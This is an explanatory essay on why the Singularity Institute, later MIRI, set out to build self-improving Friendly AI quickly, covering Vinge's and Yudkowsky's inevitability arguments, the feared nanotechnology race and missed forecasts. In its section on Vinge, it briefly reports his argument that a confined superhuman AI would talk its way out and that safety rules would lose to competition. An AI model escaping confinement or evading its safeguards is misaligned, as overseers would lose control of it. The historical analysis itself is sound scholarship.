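# "It Is Coming Anyway": Why the Singularity Institute Set Out to Build Friendly AI First, and Why It Stopped

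## Who founded the Singularity Institute in 2000, and what was it for?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, Brian Atkins and Sabine Atkins (then Sabine Stoeckel) founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a small American nonprofit, in Georgia in July 2000. They wanted to build an artificial intelligence that would keep improving itself until it was smarter than any human, and to do so before some other technology wiped out humanity. The institute became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in early 2013. It now wants the world to stop AI development altogether until someone has worked out how to give such a machine humane values.

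The founders used "superintelligence" to mean a mind that far exceeds the best human minds in practically every intellectual field. The Singularity was their name for the point at which technology first produces a smarter-than-human mind, and for the change that follows. They took the word from the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge. Vinge (1993), in *Technological Singularity*, expected technology to create such minds soon and compared the coming change to the rise of human life on Earth. In a website passage copied out by Nova (2004), in *[Prospective] The Singularity Institute*, the institute explained the word by comparison with black holes. It said that our model of physics breaks down at the centre of a black hole, and that our model of the future breaks down in the same way once the future contains minds smarter than ours. The institute also expected a snowball effect, since the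 first smarter minds could make still smarter ones.

Yudkowsky was annoyed that other people used "Singularity" for accelerating technological progress in general, or for any graph that shoots up to infinity. In a mailing list post, he pointed out that world population fits a curve that reaches infinity in 2029, which has nothing to do with intelligence. He later told readers of his website to forget the word, because it had picked up too many other meanings since the institute began.

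The institute planned to reach superintelligence by building a seed AI, a program that starts out less intelligent than a human but can redesign itself. Each new version would use its greater intelligence to improve itself further, until it surpassed humans. The programmers would only have to write something that could become superintelligent.

### From a mailing list to a charity

Yudkowsky and Brian Atkins met on the Extropian mailing list, according to *Yudkowsky* (2005), a blog's copy of the institute's Wikipedia entry from that time. Extropians were a libertarian branch of transhumanism, the view that people should use technology to outgrow human limits, and much of the early argument about the Singularity took place on their list. In September 1998, for instance, members including Finney, Hanson and Yudkowsky debated the idea with Vinge for two weeks (Finney, Hanson and colleagues,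 1998).

Yudkowsky was twenty when the institute began. According to Timelines' *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, a chronology that Issa Rice started, he wrote the first version of his essay "Staring into the Singularity" in November 1996, at seventeen, and published a first design for a self-improving AI, "Coding a Transhuman AI", in 1998. The Atkinses, whom the Singularity Institute later described as internet entrepreneurs, provided early funding. Yudkowsky wrote almost everything on paper from the founding, so the "founders' argument" is really his. According to the same 2005 entry, Brian Atkins shared the argument's central technical claim, that people could build a seed AI within a few decades given enough effort and resources.

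On 1 January 2000, in a post headed *SITE: The Plan to Singularity*, Yudkowsky told the Extropian list that his plan for reaching the Singularity was open to the public. "Assuming we get started soon, the target date is 2010," he wrote. *The Plan to Singularity* (Yudkowsky, 2000) proposed an open-source AI project that would make ordinary software cheaper to write. Companies would adopt it for the savings, an industry would grow up around it, and the industry's improvements would help with the final stage of building a seed AI. Yudkowsky called 2010 the probable deadline for beating "other, more destructive technologies", above all molecular nanotechnology (hypothetical machines that build objects atom by atom), and thought 2005 would be better.

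Yudkowsky thought the plan needed an organisation because people working full time get more done, the last stage would need rented supercomputers, and sympathisers should be able to make tax-deductible donations. He expected one or two full-time developers at the start and perhaps a couple of dozen staff once it had a large sponsor. In the long run he hoped Silicon Valley millionaires would fund it.

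On the same day, he published a statement of belief, *The Singularitarian Principles* (Yudkowsky, 2000). LessWrong's glossary entry *Singularitarianism* credits the word "Singularitarian" to an Extropian named Mark Plus. In its older sense, it covered anyone who believed that technological progress would bring about a singularity. Yudkowsky narrowed the term to activists. He defined a Singularitarian as someone who thinks it desirable to create greater-than-human intelligence by technology "and who works to that end", so believing that it will probably happen is not enough.

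He also wrote that someone who hopes to become the first superhuman and leave everybody else behind is not a Singularitarian, because the Singularity has to happen to the whole human race. A Singularitarian may believe that the first group to develop AI will control the universe, but must then be willing to let a fellow Singularitarian develop it.

Yudkowsky announced his next document, version 2.0a of his AI design, on 18 May 2000 in a post headed *SITE: Coding a Transhuman AI 2.0a*. "The theory of general intelligence has arrived," he told the list. He hurried it out in time for a meeting of the Foresight Institute, a Palo Alto organisation concerned mostly with nanotechnology.

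The founders incorporated the institute two months later, but sources disagree about the day. The 2005 Wikipedia entry gives 22 July, and Timelines gives 27 July. The 27th is better supported, because Timelines quotes a page from the institute itself that gives that date and names all three founders, while the Wikipedia entry leaves out Sabine Atkins.

By September, much of the January plan was out of date. In a note at the top of the plan, Yudkowsky explained that the institute might not need an AI industry and no longer intended to work in the open. Instead, a private research team would design the seed AI in three stages. He attributed the change to a better understanding of the problem, which might let a team manage with fewer resources than he had thought.

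The last formality was tax-exempt status, which Yudkowsky (2001) announced on 8 April 2001 in *SingInst receives tax-exempt status!*. A longer version of the news, the Foresight Institute's *Singularity Institute receives tax-exempt status*, gives the charity's long-term purpose as "to directly implement the Singularity" by designing, developing and teaching the seed AI that would become the first transhuman AI. For the time being, the institute was analysing seed AI, the Singularity itself and "Friendly AI", which the January plan had not listed among its topics.

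### Speed, or friendliness?

The two accounts of the institute's original mission seem to conflict. In its present-day history, MIRI gives the founding goal as "accelerating progress towards smarter-than-human AI", and says Yudkowsky realised sometime between 2000 and 2003 that such an AI's values would be a problem. In a January 2024 strategy update, MIRI said more bluntly that the aim in 2000 was to get to smarter-than-human AI as quickly as possible. But according to Timelines, the institute stated its primary purpose on its tax returns for 2000 to 2006 as "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence".

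*Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001) used "Friendly", with a capital F, as a technical term for an AI whose design makes it benevolent, as opposed to one that happens to behave well. MIRI's own account of its history contradicts the claim that building such an AI was the institute's purpose from the start.

The word "Friendly" on the institute's first tax return, for 2000, is poor evidence of what anyone intended in July 2000, because the return was probably filled in after the year ended, in 2001. It was a Form 990-EZ, the short form for small charities. The IRS's *Instructions for Form 990 and Form 990-EZ* (2000) restrict that form to organisations with less than $250,000 in total assets at the end of the year, a figure the institute could not have reported in July.

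The papers from before the founding suggest that the aim was speed. The table of contents that Yudkowsky posted on 1 January 2000 has about seventy headings, on subjects from patents to the emotions of transhumanists, and none is about giving the AI good goals. By far the longest section is "If nanotech comes first". He could have dealt with the AI's motives under another heading, such as "Transcendence", so the list doesn't prove that he ignored them, but it gives a fair idea of what he was worried about. In the plan's statement of purpose, the AI simply improves itself until "it can decide what to do next".

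Yudkowsky cared how things turned out. In the *Principles*, he wrote of healing the planet and of the 150,000 people who die every day. But he had expected goodness to come with intelligence, and recalled a time when he "was sure that superintelligent meant super-ethical". Someone who believes that has little reason to do anything except hurry, and he wrote that humanity's best chance of survival lay in "creating the Singularity as fast as possible". He thought that even if any superintelligence were certain to exterminate humanity, himself included, creating one might still be a goal all of humanity could share, because dying to make something better seemed less pointless to him than dying of old age.

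Yudkowsky revised the *Principles* on 19 April 2001 and last modified the *Plan* six days later, so not every sentence in them dates from January 2000. Right after recalling his old certainty about super-ethical machines, he writes that "with the invention of Friendly AI, things have gotten a bit more complicated". He is looking back at an earlier opinion, so he can hardly have written this on the day he first published the document. The remark fits the spring of 2001 very well. The tax-exemption announcement, which mentions Friendly AI, came out around 8 April, and Timelines dates version 0.9 of *Creating Friendly AI* to 18 April, the day before Yudkowsky revised the *Principles*. The finished version followed on 15 June.

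The institute therefore began using the word "Friendly" at some point between January 2000 and April 2001. These documents don't show whether the founders were already using it when they incorporated, halfway through that period. But the project began as an attempt to reach superintelligence quickly, and within about nine months of incorporation the institute had added the requirement that the superintelligence be benevolent.

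The institute kept its old goal after adding the new requirement. The announcement that mentions Friendly AI still gives its purpose as bringing about the Singularity, and in 2004 the institute's website, as Nova quoted it, still described a nonprofit "devoted solely to creating the Singularity". MIRI's account of how the institute started is correct, as is the tax returns' account of what it soon became. For the first several years, the institute wanted to build a Friendly AI soon, and saw no conflict between making it friendly and building it soon. It did not change the purpose on its returns until 2007.

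### The founding argument

Yudkowsky never set out the case for the institute as a numbered proof. Most of it is in the *Principles*, in the parts headed "Solidarity" and "Nonsuppression", and it comes to this:

1. Humanity cannot avoid the issue. If our species survives long enough, somebody will eventually build a superintelligence, whatever safeguards are in place. The other way it can go is that somebody builds a superweapon first. "We can only choose which will come first," Yudkowsky wrote.
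2. Of the things that could come first, AI is the best. A nanotechnological weapon destroys whatever its owner points it at, whereas an intelligence "can have conscience".
3. Suppression fails. If the democracies ban a dangerous technology, rogue states or terrorists will develop it in secret. Yudkowsky compared the attempt to steering a car by shooting out its tyres.
4. So build the AI, and build it well.

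Each step depends on the one before. Without the first, building nothing would have been an option. Without the third, a group that feared nanotechnology could have lobbied against it and left AI for another century. The second step is short, but the argument depends on it most heavily, because in early 2000 Yudkowsky's confidence that the machine would turn out well rested almost entirely on the hope that a very intelligent mind would also be a good one. The words "and build it well" reflect his view in 2001, when he had stopped taking that for granted and begun to treat benevolence as something the programmers would have to design.

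## Why did the founders think that superintelligence could not be prevented?

The idea that somebody will eventually build a superintelligence predates the founders and goes back in part to the British mathematician Irving John Good. His *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1966) opens with the claim that human survival depends on "the early construction" of such a machine.

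Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Since designing machines is one of those activities, he expected the same snowball effect that the institute later did, and called it an "intelligence explosion". He concluded that the first such machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, as long as it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

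Gizmodo calls this a "simple and elegant proof", but at most it proves something about what happens after the first machine exists. It gives no reason why anybody has to build that machine. Good only forecast that somebody would more probably than not build one within the twentieth century, and he was wrong. His opening sentence reads more like advice than prediction, because if our survival depends on building the machine early, then presumably we might build it late or never.

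### Vinge's argument from competition

The missing reason came from Vinge, who argued that nobody can stop superhuman minds from coming. Yudkowsky had first seen the word "Singularity" in Vinge's book *True Names and Other Dangers*, but this argument appeared in a later essay, *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993), which Vinge wrote for a NASA-sponsored symposium. In it, he quoted Good's argument and then asked whether people could avoid the outcome.

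Vinge began with the possibility that the Singularity can't happen at all. At a 1992 workshop on thinking machines, most participants thought that computers were ten to forty years from matching the brain's raw computing power. But a minority suspected that single neurons compute far more than generally believed. If so, the computers of the day might have been ten billion times too weak, and Vinge wrote that we might then never see a Singularity. Hardware would stop improving in the early 2000s, leaving us with some very powerful machines that never "wake up".

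Vinge wrote that "if the technological Singularity can happen, it will". He reasoned that every advance in automation gives whoever has it an economic, military or even artistic advantage over their rivals, so a country that outlaws the advance leaves that advantage to somebody else. Since everyone is in the same position, everyone carries on, including those who are frightened of where it leads. Vinge thought that progress would continue even if every government in the world understood the threat and was in "deadly fear of it". On this argument, people could build a superintelligence without wanting one, because they would only need to keep wanting the next improvement.

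Vinge used the same reasoning against attempts to make the machines safe. Eric Drexler, the best-known advocate of nanotechnology, had suggested physically confining superhuman machines or building rules into them. Vinge replied that a mind thinking a million times faster than the people confining it would eventually talk its way out. He also thought that rules strict enough to make a machine safe would also make it less capable than an unrestricted one, so competition would favour the more dangerous machine.

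A ban would also have to cover more than AI research. Vinge listed three other routes to superhuman intelligence: large computer networks that "wake up", very close links between people and computers, and biological improvements to the brain. He gave this variety as another reason for confidence that superhuman intelligence would arrive. He thought better networks and interfaces were already making people more capable, mostly without their developers noticing that this was a step towards the Singularity. Even if a government could define and ban AI research, it could hardly ban improvements in how people use computers.

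Vinge based his dates largely on the steady improvement of computer hardware, and said he would be surprised if superintelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. That trend helps estimate when computers might be powerful enough, but it doesn't show whether anyone could stop people from building a mind with them.

Vinge's argument is weakest at the last step. A better factory robot or missile guidance system helps its owner, but Vinge said that a superhuman machine would no more be humanity's tool than humans are the tools of rabbits. If nobody can control it, building it first gives you no advantage over your rivals, and a competitor who understood this would have a very good reason to stop just short. The argument therefore works only if competitors don't believe Vinge, or can't tell which improvement will be the last. He gave some grounds for expecting the latter, since he thought the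 event would probably surprise even the researchers involved, and imagined one of them protesting that they had only been "tweaking some parameters". This is probably the best defence of his view, but it makes the outcome depend on ignorance, which people can sometimes reduce.

Vinge called the Singularity an inevitable consequence of human competitiveness and the possibilities of technology, but added that "we are the initiators". He compared it to an avalanche set off by something small. He thought people could still choose the initial conditions, though he admitted that it might not be clear which nudge was the right one. The founders took much the same position seven years later.

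### Yudkowsky's argument from time

Yudkowsky also used the competition argument, mostly to object to banning nanotechnology. But his main argument that superintelligence is unavoidable, in the "Solidarity" section of the *Principles*, relies on time.

He wrote that if humanity survives for another thousand years, somebody will sooner or later create an AI or start tinkering with the human brain to make it smarter, "no matter what safeguards are in place". Within a million years, evolution would make humans smarter. Within a few hundred billion years, the universe will become unliveable unless some intelligence intervenes. Our species therefore can't continue forever with the kind of minds it has now.

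People could also destroy themselves, and Yudkowsky thought a war fought with nanotechnology was the most likely way. If either superintelligence or self-destruction could happen in any given year, one eventually will, and the only question is which comes first. If, for example, a superweapon that ends civilisation is twice as likely as a superintelligence every year, the weapon comes first about two times in three. People could improve those odds by speeding up the AI or slowing down the weapon, but Yudkowsky ruled out slowing the weapon for separate reasons.

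The argument depends mainly on the thousand-year claim. The claim about evolution is doubtful, because natural selection favours whatever leaves the most descendants, and that need not be greater intelligence. This hardly matters, though, because a species that kept its laboratories running for a million years would surely create superintelligence before evolution did.

Yudkowsky also appealed to the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why we see no sign of aliens in such a large and old universe. He argued that if a species could go on indefinitely with ordinary minds, some earlier one would have spread everywhere by now, including to Earth. None has, so he concluded that something must happen to all of them, even though some presumably tried to avoid it with more discipline than humans could manage.

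The Fermi paradox doesn't add much to Yudkowsky's case, because you would expect a superintelligence to spread through the universe too, and we see no sign of one. He admitted that he couldn't think of *any* fate for an intelligent species that fitted the evidence. Intelligent life may also be so rare that there were no earlier species whose fate needs explaining.

In the *Plan*, Yudkowsky argued that even a nuclear war would probably leave survivors and set humanity back by ten to fifty years, after which people would end up "in pretty much the same situation". He therefore suggested an "Australian Backup Initiative", which would store the basic insights of AI research somewhere likely to survive the war, so that the next attempt might go better. He also discussed survival stations in space, because he thought that as long as intelligence survived somewhere in the Solar System, someone would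 eventually code an AI.

### "But someone will"

In an appendix to the *Plan*, Yudkowsky listed rules for what he called navigation, the art of choosing between possible futures. One rule was to assume that in any large group of people, at least one will take the action the planner is worried about. Elsewhere he called a similar idea the "But someone will" rule and applied it to publicity. He saw little point in keeping quiet about the more alarming aspects of the Singularity, since somebody else would spread the idea anyway.

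Simple arithmetic supports this rule. If one person doing the feared thing is enough, persuading almost everybody not to do it will not prevent it. If *N* people could each do it, and each independently has a probability *p* of doing so, the chance that at least one does is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*. With a million people and a one-in-a-million chance for each, this is about 63%. With ten million people, it is over 99.99%.

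But this rule only works for things that one person can do, such as leaking a secret or spreading an idea. According to the *Plan*, a transhuman AI would take more genius than any breakthrough in human history, and a private effort probably wouldn't be fast enough without the help of an entire industry. Yudkowsky soon decided that a private research team might manage after all, but even a team needs money and computers, and other people may notice it or refuse to help. The rule fits superintelligence better as it gets cheaper to build.

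It's also advice for planners. An engineer can assume that a part will fail, and design around the failure, without having shown that it will. In the same way, you can sensibly plan for a superintelligence without proof that somebody will build one.

### How certain was it supposed to be?

When people call superintelligence inevitable, they can mean at least three things:

- It is certain to arrive, whatever happens.
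- It is certain to arrive unless a catastrophe comes first.
- It is likely enough that people should plan for it.

The founders believed that superintelligence would arrive unless a catastrophe came first. Yudkowsky began his thousand-year argument with "If humanity survives", and the remark about somebody eventually coding an AI has a similar condition. A catastrophe would have to be extreme to prevent the Singularity permanently. In the *Plan*, Yudkowsky defined failure as any event that sterilises the Earth and destroys all intelligent life in the Solar System.

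He also expected such a catastrophe if nobody intervened. In his projection, nanotechnological weapons would destroy the world before anyone built a superintelligence. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that the founders thought superintelligence was certain.

The founders also rejected fate. Under the heading "Ultratechnology" in the *Principles*, Yudkowsky insisted that the Singularity was a natural event with ordinary causes, which would happen because people made it happen. If something will occur regardless of what anyone does, he wrote, "then that's destiny". He would accept Singularitarians who privately believed that the Singularity was humanity's inevitable destiny for moral reasons, as long as they kept quiet. He expected that if the movement went public, it would get "a lot of loonies" who ignored this principle.

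The *Plan* takes the same attitude. Yudkowsky called it an "interventionist timeline", meaning that it described how to change the future instead of predicting it. For each possible action, a navigator estimates the probability of each future, multiplies it by how good that future would be, and adds up the results. The navigator then picks the action with the highest total. An action matters to the extent that it shifts the probabilities. If the Singularity had been certain, no action could have changed its probability.

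In Yudkowsky's worked example, one action leads to a nanotechnological war with a probability of 30% and to the Singularity with a probability of 50%. A second action lowers these figures to 20% and 45%. If every other future counts as neutral, the second action is better whenever the war is more than half as bad as the Singularity is good, even though it makes the Singularity less likely. The numbers were only an illustration, and Yudkowsky said he had never done the arithmetic for a real decision. But for each action the two probabilities add up to less than 100%, so even his own example left some chance that neither event would happen, at least for a while.

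By 2012, people at the institute were making a more modest claim. Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012), in *Intelligence Explosion*, weighed the evidence for "a substantial chance" of human-level AI before 2100, and for a good chance that vastly superhuman AI would follow. That is enough to justify working on the problem, and much easier to defend than certainty. But it doesn't establish Yudkowsky's conclusion that people can only choose whether superintelligence or disaster comes first, which assumes that one or the other is bound to happen. If there is only a substantial chance of superintelligence, people could also try to reduce that chance, and ruling out this option would take a further argument.

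### When does competition decide?

Vinge's claim about competition is a version of technological determinism, the view that technology develops by its own logic and shapes society. Many scholars of technology hold the opposing view, constructivism, which says that people and institutions shape technology. Dafoe, who studies the risks of AI at Google DeepMind, thinks both sides can be right, depending mainly on the scale you look at. In a single laboratory over a few years, you mostly see people making choices. Over centuries and across many rival states, competition matters more, because states that turn down a powerful technology tend to lose out to states that adopt it. Dafoe calls this mechanism "military–economic adaptationism".

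This is close to what Vinge had in mind, but it shows more clearly where the argument might fail. Competition can select a technology only if it gives its owner more military or economic power and rivals can exploit the difference. This pressure should be much weaker if one country or alliance has no serious rivals, or if everyone can see that a technology would ruin whoever built it.

The pressure also varies. Milner and Solstad argue in *Technological Change and the International System* that the structure of the international system affects how hard states compete, and therefore how willing their leaders are to speed up the adoption of new technology. Countries adopt it partly to avoid being vulnerable to attack or coercion. This supports Vinge's view that fear of rivals drives technology forward, but it also means that the drive depends on political conditions, whereas Vinge attributed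 it to humans' "natural competitiveness". And most states adopt technology that somebody else invented. How quickly an invention spreads is a different question from whether anyone will make it, which is what matters for the first superintelligence.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom later stated the general idea more carefully as the technological completion conjecture. According to this conjecture, unless scientific and technological development effectively ceases, humanity will obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide. The conjecture is about capabilities, so it doesn't matter whether superintelligence arrives through AI or through better brains, just as it didn't matter in Yudkowsky's thousand-year argument. It also allows for Vinge's worry, since it only applies to possible technologies.

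Bostrom's exception is wider than Yudkowsky's. Development could cease because everybody was dead, but also because a civilisation stagnated or decided to stop. Under his conjecture, if AI were banned forever but the rest of science carried on, somebody would still eventually build superintelligence. But Bostrom offers this only as a conjecture, and he sets no date.

### What "sooner or later" leaves out

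Yudkowsky's argument depends almost entirely on having unlimited time. If there is a 1% chance every year that somebody builds a superintelligence, the chance is about 10% over a decade, 63% over a century, and more than 99.99% over a thousand years. If the yearly chance is ten times smaller, the chance over a decade drops to 1%, but over ten thousand years it is again above 99.99%.

Superintelligence arrives "sooner or later" in both cases, but the people living through them have very different chances of seeing it. Leaving catastrophes aside, a child born in 2000 who lives to eighty has a better than even chance in the first case and about an 8% chance in the second. Someone can therefore be nearly sure that something will happen eventually and still know almost nothing about whether it will happen in the next ten years.

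Superintelligence isn't inevitable, even given unlimited time, if the chance of someone building it each year falls fast enough. If that chance started at 1% and halved every year, perhaps because a prohibition became steadily more effective, the total chance over all future years would be less than 2%. To prove that superintelligence was inevitable, Yudkowsky needed to show that no safeguard could keep the chance falling this fast. He asserted that none could, and his only evidence about other civilisations was that we see no sign of them.

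Yudkowsky more or less granted that people could delay the Singularity. In the *Plan*, he quoted what he called Clemmensen's Law, which holds that moderate changes to society will hardly affect when the Singularity comes, but that a radical change would probably delay it. In the *Principles*, he asked why people should leave the matter to a later generation, even if that were possible. He thought the later generation would face the same choice, and many people then living would have died of old age in the meantime. His four grandparents were all still alive, and he did not want them to die.

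This assumes that the later generation would be no better at building a superintelligence safely. If it understood the problem better, it would face the same choice with much better odds. Preferring to build superintelligence early is also different from believing that nobody can prevent it. Yudkowsky based the target date of 2010 on his guess about how soon somebody would build nanotechnological weapons, not on the thousand-year argument.

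## Why did they think AI had to arrive before nanotechnology?

Drexler popularised molecular nanotechnology in his book *Engines of Creation* (1986). He described "assemblers", machines about the size of large molecules that would put atoms and small molecules together according to a design. Assemblers could also build more assemblers, so their number would double repeatedly, and there would soon be enough to make almost anything cheaply, including weapons. Most of what scientists call nanotechnology today, such as coatings and very fine powders, has little to do with assemblers.

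Drexler himself worried about the military uses. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' introduction to *The stealth threat*, an interview with him, lists "a miniaturized arms race" among his concerns. According to a passage Anissimov quotes from Ed Regis's book *Nano*, Drexler reasoned that if somebody was going to develop nanotechnology anyway, a free democracy had to do it first, because the first country to have it would dominate the world. Yudkowsky later reasoned in much the same way, but he wanted AI to come before nanotechnology.

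The best-known danger is "grey goo", an accident in which self-copying machines escape and turn everything they touch into more of themselves. Around the start of 1999, Yudkowsky warned that researchers would naively publish their methods and that someone would then reduce the Earth to grey goo. By August he was more afraid of armies, and wrote in *Navigating nano, AI, and uploading (was IA vs AI)* (Yudkowsky, 1999) that he was worried about "deliberately developed weapons", not goo. In the *Plan*, he called a war fought with such weapons "nanowar" and thought it far more likely and far more deadly than an accident.

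### Why deterrence might fail

During the Cold War, neither superpower could destroy enough of the other's nuclear weapons in a surprise attack to escape retaliation. In the *Plan*, Yudkowsky argued that nuclear weapons have several built-in limitations that make nuclear war unlikely, and that nanotechnological weapons lack them. He cited three discussions that had convinced him: "MNT and the World System" (MNT is molecular nanotechnology), "Nanotechnology and International Security", and a debate about nanowar on the Extropian list.

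Thomas McCarthy wrote the essay on the world system. Geoff Holland, of the Institute for Global Futures Research, complained in March 2000 that McCarthy kept saying what nanotechnology *will* do, and asked for definitions and a time frame. Holland pointed out that people in 1950 had expected everyone to have a robot at home by 1970.

The other essay, *Nanotechnology and International Security*, is a draft paper from the late 1990s by Mark Gubrud of the University of Maryland. Yudkowsky called it the "only halfway sane analysis" he had seen. It explains the problem much more clearly than the *Plan* does.

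Gubrud thought that an assembler, a self-copying machine, might copy itself in as little as fifteen minutes. At that rate, a country that began arming itself with assemblers an hour before its rival would have sixteen times as many, at least until it ran short of materials or energy. He thought a lead of only a few to one might be enough to win with a surprise attack, so neither side could safely wait to see what the other did.

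He also expected the new weapons to undermine retaliation. Submarines carrying nuclear missiles deter an attack because the enemy can't find them, but countries could fill the oceans with tiny sensors to locate them. Insect-sized machines might slip across a border and disable land-based missiles, and assemblers could dig enough deep shelters to protect a whole population from a limited nuclear attack. A government might then believe it could win. In the oceans and in space, where opposing machines would mingle, the side that attacked everywhere at once would have an advantage.

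Yudkowsky added that countries could develop nanotechnology with less visible preparation than nuclear weapons, and would gain more by using it. He thought a nuclear power might attack first if it felt threatened. Anders Sandberg, another contributor to these debates, wrote in March 2000 that deterrence works between a few rational parties, but not if there are many of them or nobody can tell where an attack came from. Billy Brown thought fully mature nanotechnology would favour the defender, though he doubted humanity would survive long enough to develop it.

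All this gives good reasons to fear nanotechnology if it works as Drexler described, but no reason to expect it by 2010. Gubrud wrote that there was no race to develop assemblers and that "no one is even close". He also proposed a political answer of arms control, inspections and eventually an international security system, though he admitted that it would take unprecedented cooperation.

Gubrud expected advanced AI to cause the same instability, because it could automate military production completely. This was a problem for a plan to save the world with AI. In the August 1999 exchange, a list member called den Otter objected that a superintelligence would be a far more formidable weapon than nanotechnology, since it could keep inventing new ways to get past defences. Yudkowsky replied that this made little difference, because either could kill everybody and only the AI could have a conscience.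 But he conceded that he might be as naive about the military uses of AI as the nanotechnologists were about the military uses of nanotechnology. He hoped that a self-improving AI would jump from below human intelligence to far above it so suddenly that nobody would have time to use it as a weapon.

### How the dates led to 2010

In Appendix A of the *Plan*, Yudkowsky compared technologies by their "Current Rate No Singularity" (CRNS) dates. A technology's CRNS date is when it would arrive if research continued at its present pace and none of the other breakthroughs came first. AI's CRNS date, for example, ignores the possibility of nanotechnology supplying much faster computers.

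| Technology | CRNS date |
|---|---|
| Molecular nanotechnology | 2010, or earlier |
| Adults with brains re-engineered for greater rationality | 2015 |
| AI | 2020 |
| Headbands that link a brain to a computer to make the wearer smarter | 2020 |
| Contributions from people with brains modified in childhood | 2030 |
| Uploading (copying a human mind into a computer) | 2040 |
| Widespread uploading | 2060 |

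He called these his best guesses and didn't explain where most of them came from. For nanotechnology, he started with Drexler's prediction of 2015, which *Wired* had quoted in 1995, and adjusted it for other experts' views and later news. This gave him a 95% chance that it would arrive between 2002 and 2020, with 2012 as the halfway point. He then moved the halfway point to 2010 or earlier because of reported breakthroughs and large investments.

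The uploading date had weaker support. In August 1999, Yudkowsky attributed it to a paper by the nanotechnology researcher Ralph Merkle. When den Otter said he couldn't find the estimate there, Yudkowsky looked again and agreed. The paper was about mapping the brain's wiring, which he didn't think would preserve a mind. He still seemed to remember an estimate of 2040 from somewhere, and 2040 is the date in the *Plan*.

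By these estimates, nanotechnology would arrive about ten years before AI if nobody intervened. To reverse the order, somebody had to finish the AI by 2010. Yudkowsky's preference for 2005 makes sense, because an AI finished in 2010 would have had no better than an even chance of arriving before nanotechnology.

Uploading would have had to come thirty years ahead of schedule, which Yudkowsky considered basically impossible. He also thought AI was easier to speed up with more money. You could at least try to run an AI on a network of home computers, whereas uploading without nanotechnology would need a huge laboratory. Den Otter suggested that nanotechnology would itself make uploading possible by about 2020. Yudkowsky agreed that it would help, but he guessed that uploading would follow about four years after nanotechnology, and he expected self-copying weapons after three months.

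Some transhumanists preferred uploading because they trusted a mind that had started out human. In the *Plan*, Yudkowsky asked them not to sabotage AI research even if they were right, since a fight between the two camps would delay both technologies and make nanowar more likely.

He also had a fallback in case nanotechnology came first. Nanotechnology would provide enormously powerful computers, so he proposed designing a "brute-force" seed AI in advance, which would make up for its lack of intelligence by searching through far more possibilities, roughly as Deep Blue had done to beat Garry Kasparov at chess. This would work only if the computers came before the weapons. In a message to someone who hoped to prevent a nanowar, Yudkowsky (2000) asked for at least a couple of years between the first nanocomputers and the war. He wanted four people, including himself, to have machines that could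 perform at least 10^17 operations per second, and probably 10^21.

### Does putting survival first mean hurrying?

The two actions in Yudkowsky's example from the *Plan* are useful for checking this. The first (A1) carries more risk of nanowar than the second (A2), but also a better chance of the Singularity. Suppose that the Singularity is worth 1, nanowar is worth *w*, and every other future is worth 0. Multiplying each value by its probability gives:

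- A1 is worth 0.50 + 0.30*w*
- A2 is worth 0.45 + 0.20*w*

A1 is better than A2 only if 0.05 + 0.10*w* is greater than zero, so *w* must be greater than −0.5. If nanowar is as bad as the Singularity is good, *w* is −1, so A1 is worth 0.20 and A2 is worth 0.25. If nanowar is ten times as bad, *w* is −10, so A1 is worth −2.50 and A2 is worth −1.55.

Yudkowsky's first rule of navigation was "Don't toast the planet", so he would presumably have put *w* far below −0.5. He should then choose A2. Someone who puts survival first must sometimes give up some chance of success to avoid a disaster.

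Counting every other future as worthless also biases the comparison against A2, which leaves a 35% chance that neither event happens, compared with 20% for A1. People in that future could still build a superintelligence later, so it should be worth something. If it is worth a third as much as the Singularity, A2 is the better choice whenever nanowar has negative value.

Yudkowsky nevertheless treated survival as a reason to hurry, because he thought either self-destruction or superintelligence had to come eventually. If so, any reduction in the chance of nanowar increases the chance of the Singularity by the same amount. The action that makes the Singularity most likely is then also the safest, and nobody needs to decide how bad the war would be. The argument fails if there is a third possibility, such as a long peace in which nobody builds either technology.

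The sum also counts every Singularity as equally good, including one that kills everybody. Yudkowsky wrote that nanotechnology was so close that humanity couldn't risk being picky "at all" about which kind of Singularity it got.

### What happened to the forecasts

Yudkowsky had given a 95% chance that molecular manufacturing would arrive within a period ending in 2020, but nobody had achieved it by then. Kosal wrote in *Military Applications of Nanotechnology* that the suggested new class of weapons that would change world politics "remains to be realized". *My thoughts on nanotechnology strategy research as an EA*, a forum post about the risks, still describes the technology as something people might develop in the future.

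Other people who took nanotechnology seriously also expected it early. In August 2003, Chris Phoenix of the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology saw "very little doubt" that it would arrive within three decades and thought it might take only ten years, according to The Kurzweil Library's *Molecular Manufacturing* (2003). The Foresight Institute's later essay *Singularity, part 4* offered a guess of 2030 or even 2040, on the grounds that nobody was going to fund the necessary crash programme.

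Yudkowsky's forecast for AI also failed. In October 2001, he described his estimate for the Singularity as a curve that peaked at 2008–2010 and fell below 5% at 2005 and 2020. His estimate was earlier than the *Plan*'s date for AI because he assumed that the institute would be working on the problem. He also assumed that there would be no nuclear war or violent revolt against technology.

In another post, on 16 October, Yudkowsky gave a 90% probability that the Singularity would come between 2005 and 2020, or between 2005 and 2025 if there was no organised effort. He called it "absurd" to project a Singularity in 2050 and mocked people who chose distant dates to avoid looking foolish, adding, "If I'm wrong, I'm wrong." By January 2002, he thought 2008–2015 were the most likely years. No seed AI had made itself smarter than humans by 2025.

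Both technologies were late, and the *Plan* probably had their order wrong too. If they had been late by the same amount, the race would have been just as close. But the Foresight Institute's *Nanotech and AI*, another later post, gives a guess of about a decade for real AI and a further decade for real nanotechnology. If AI was going to come first without any help, nobody needed to speed it up to beat nanotechnology.

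It can still be sensible to prepare for an early deadline that probably won't come. Yudkowsky wrote that a navigator should plan for anything with a reasonable chance of happening, and that he couldn't count on having until 2020. That is a good rule when preparing does little harm. But if building an AI quickly makes it more likely to turn out badly, preparing for a deadline that never comes could cause the catastrophe.

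### Is there still a reason to hurry?

Anyone making the same argument about a weapon other than nanotechnology would have to show that it was likely to arrive before AI, and that a hurried AI would be less dangerous than the weapon.

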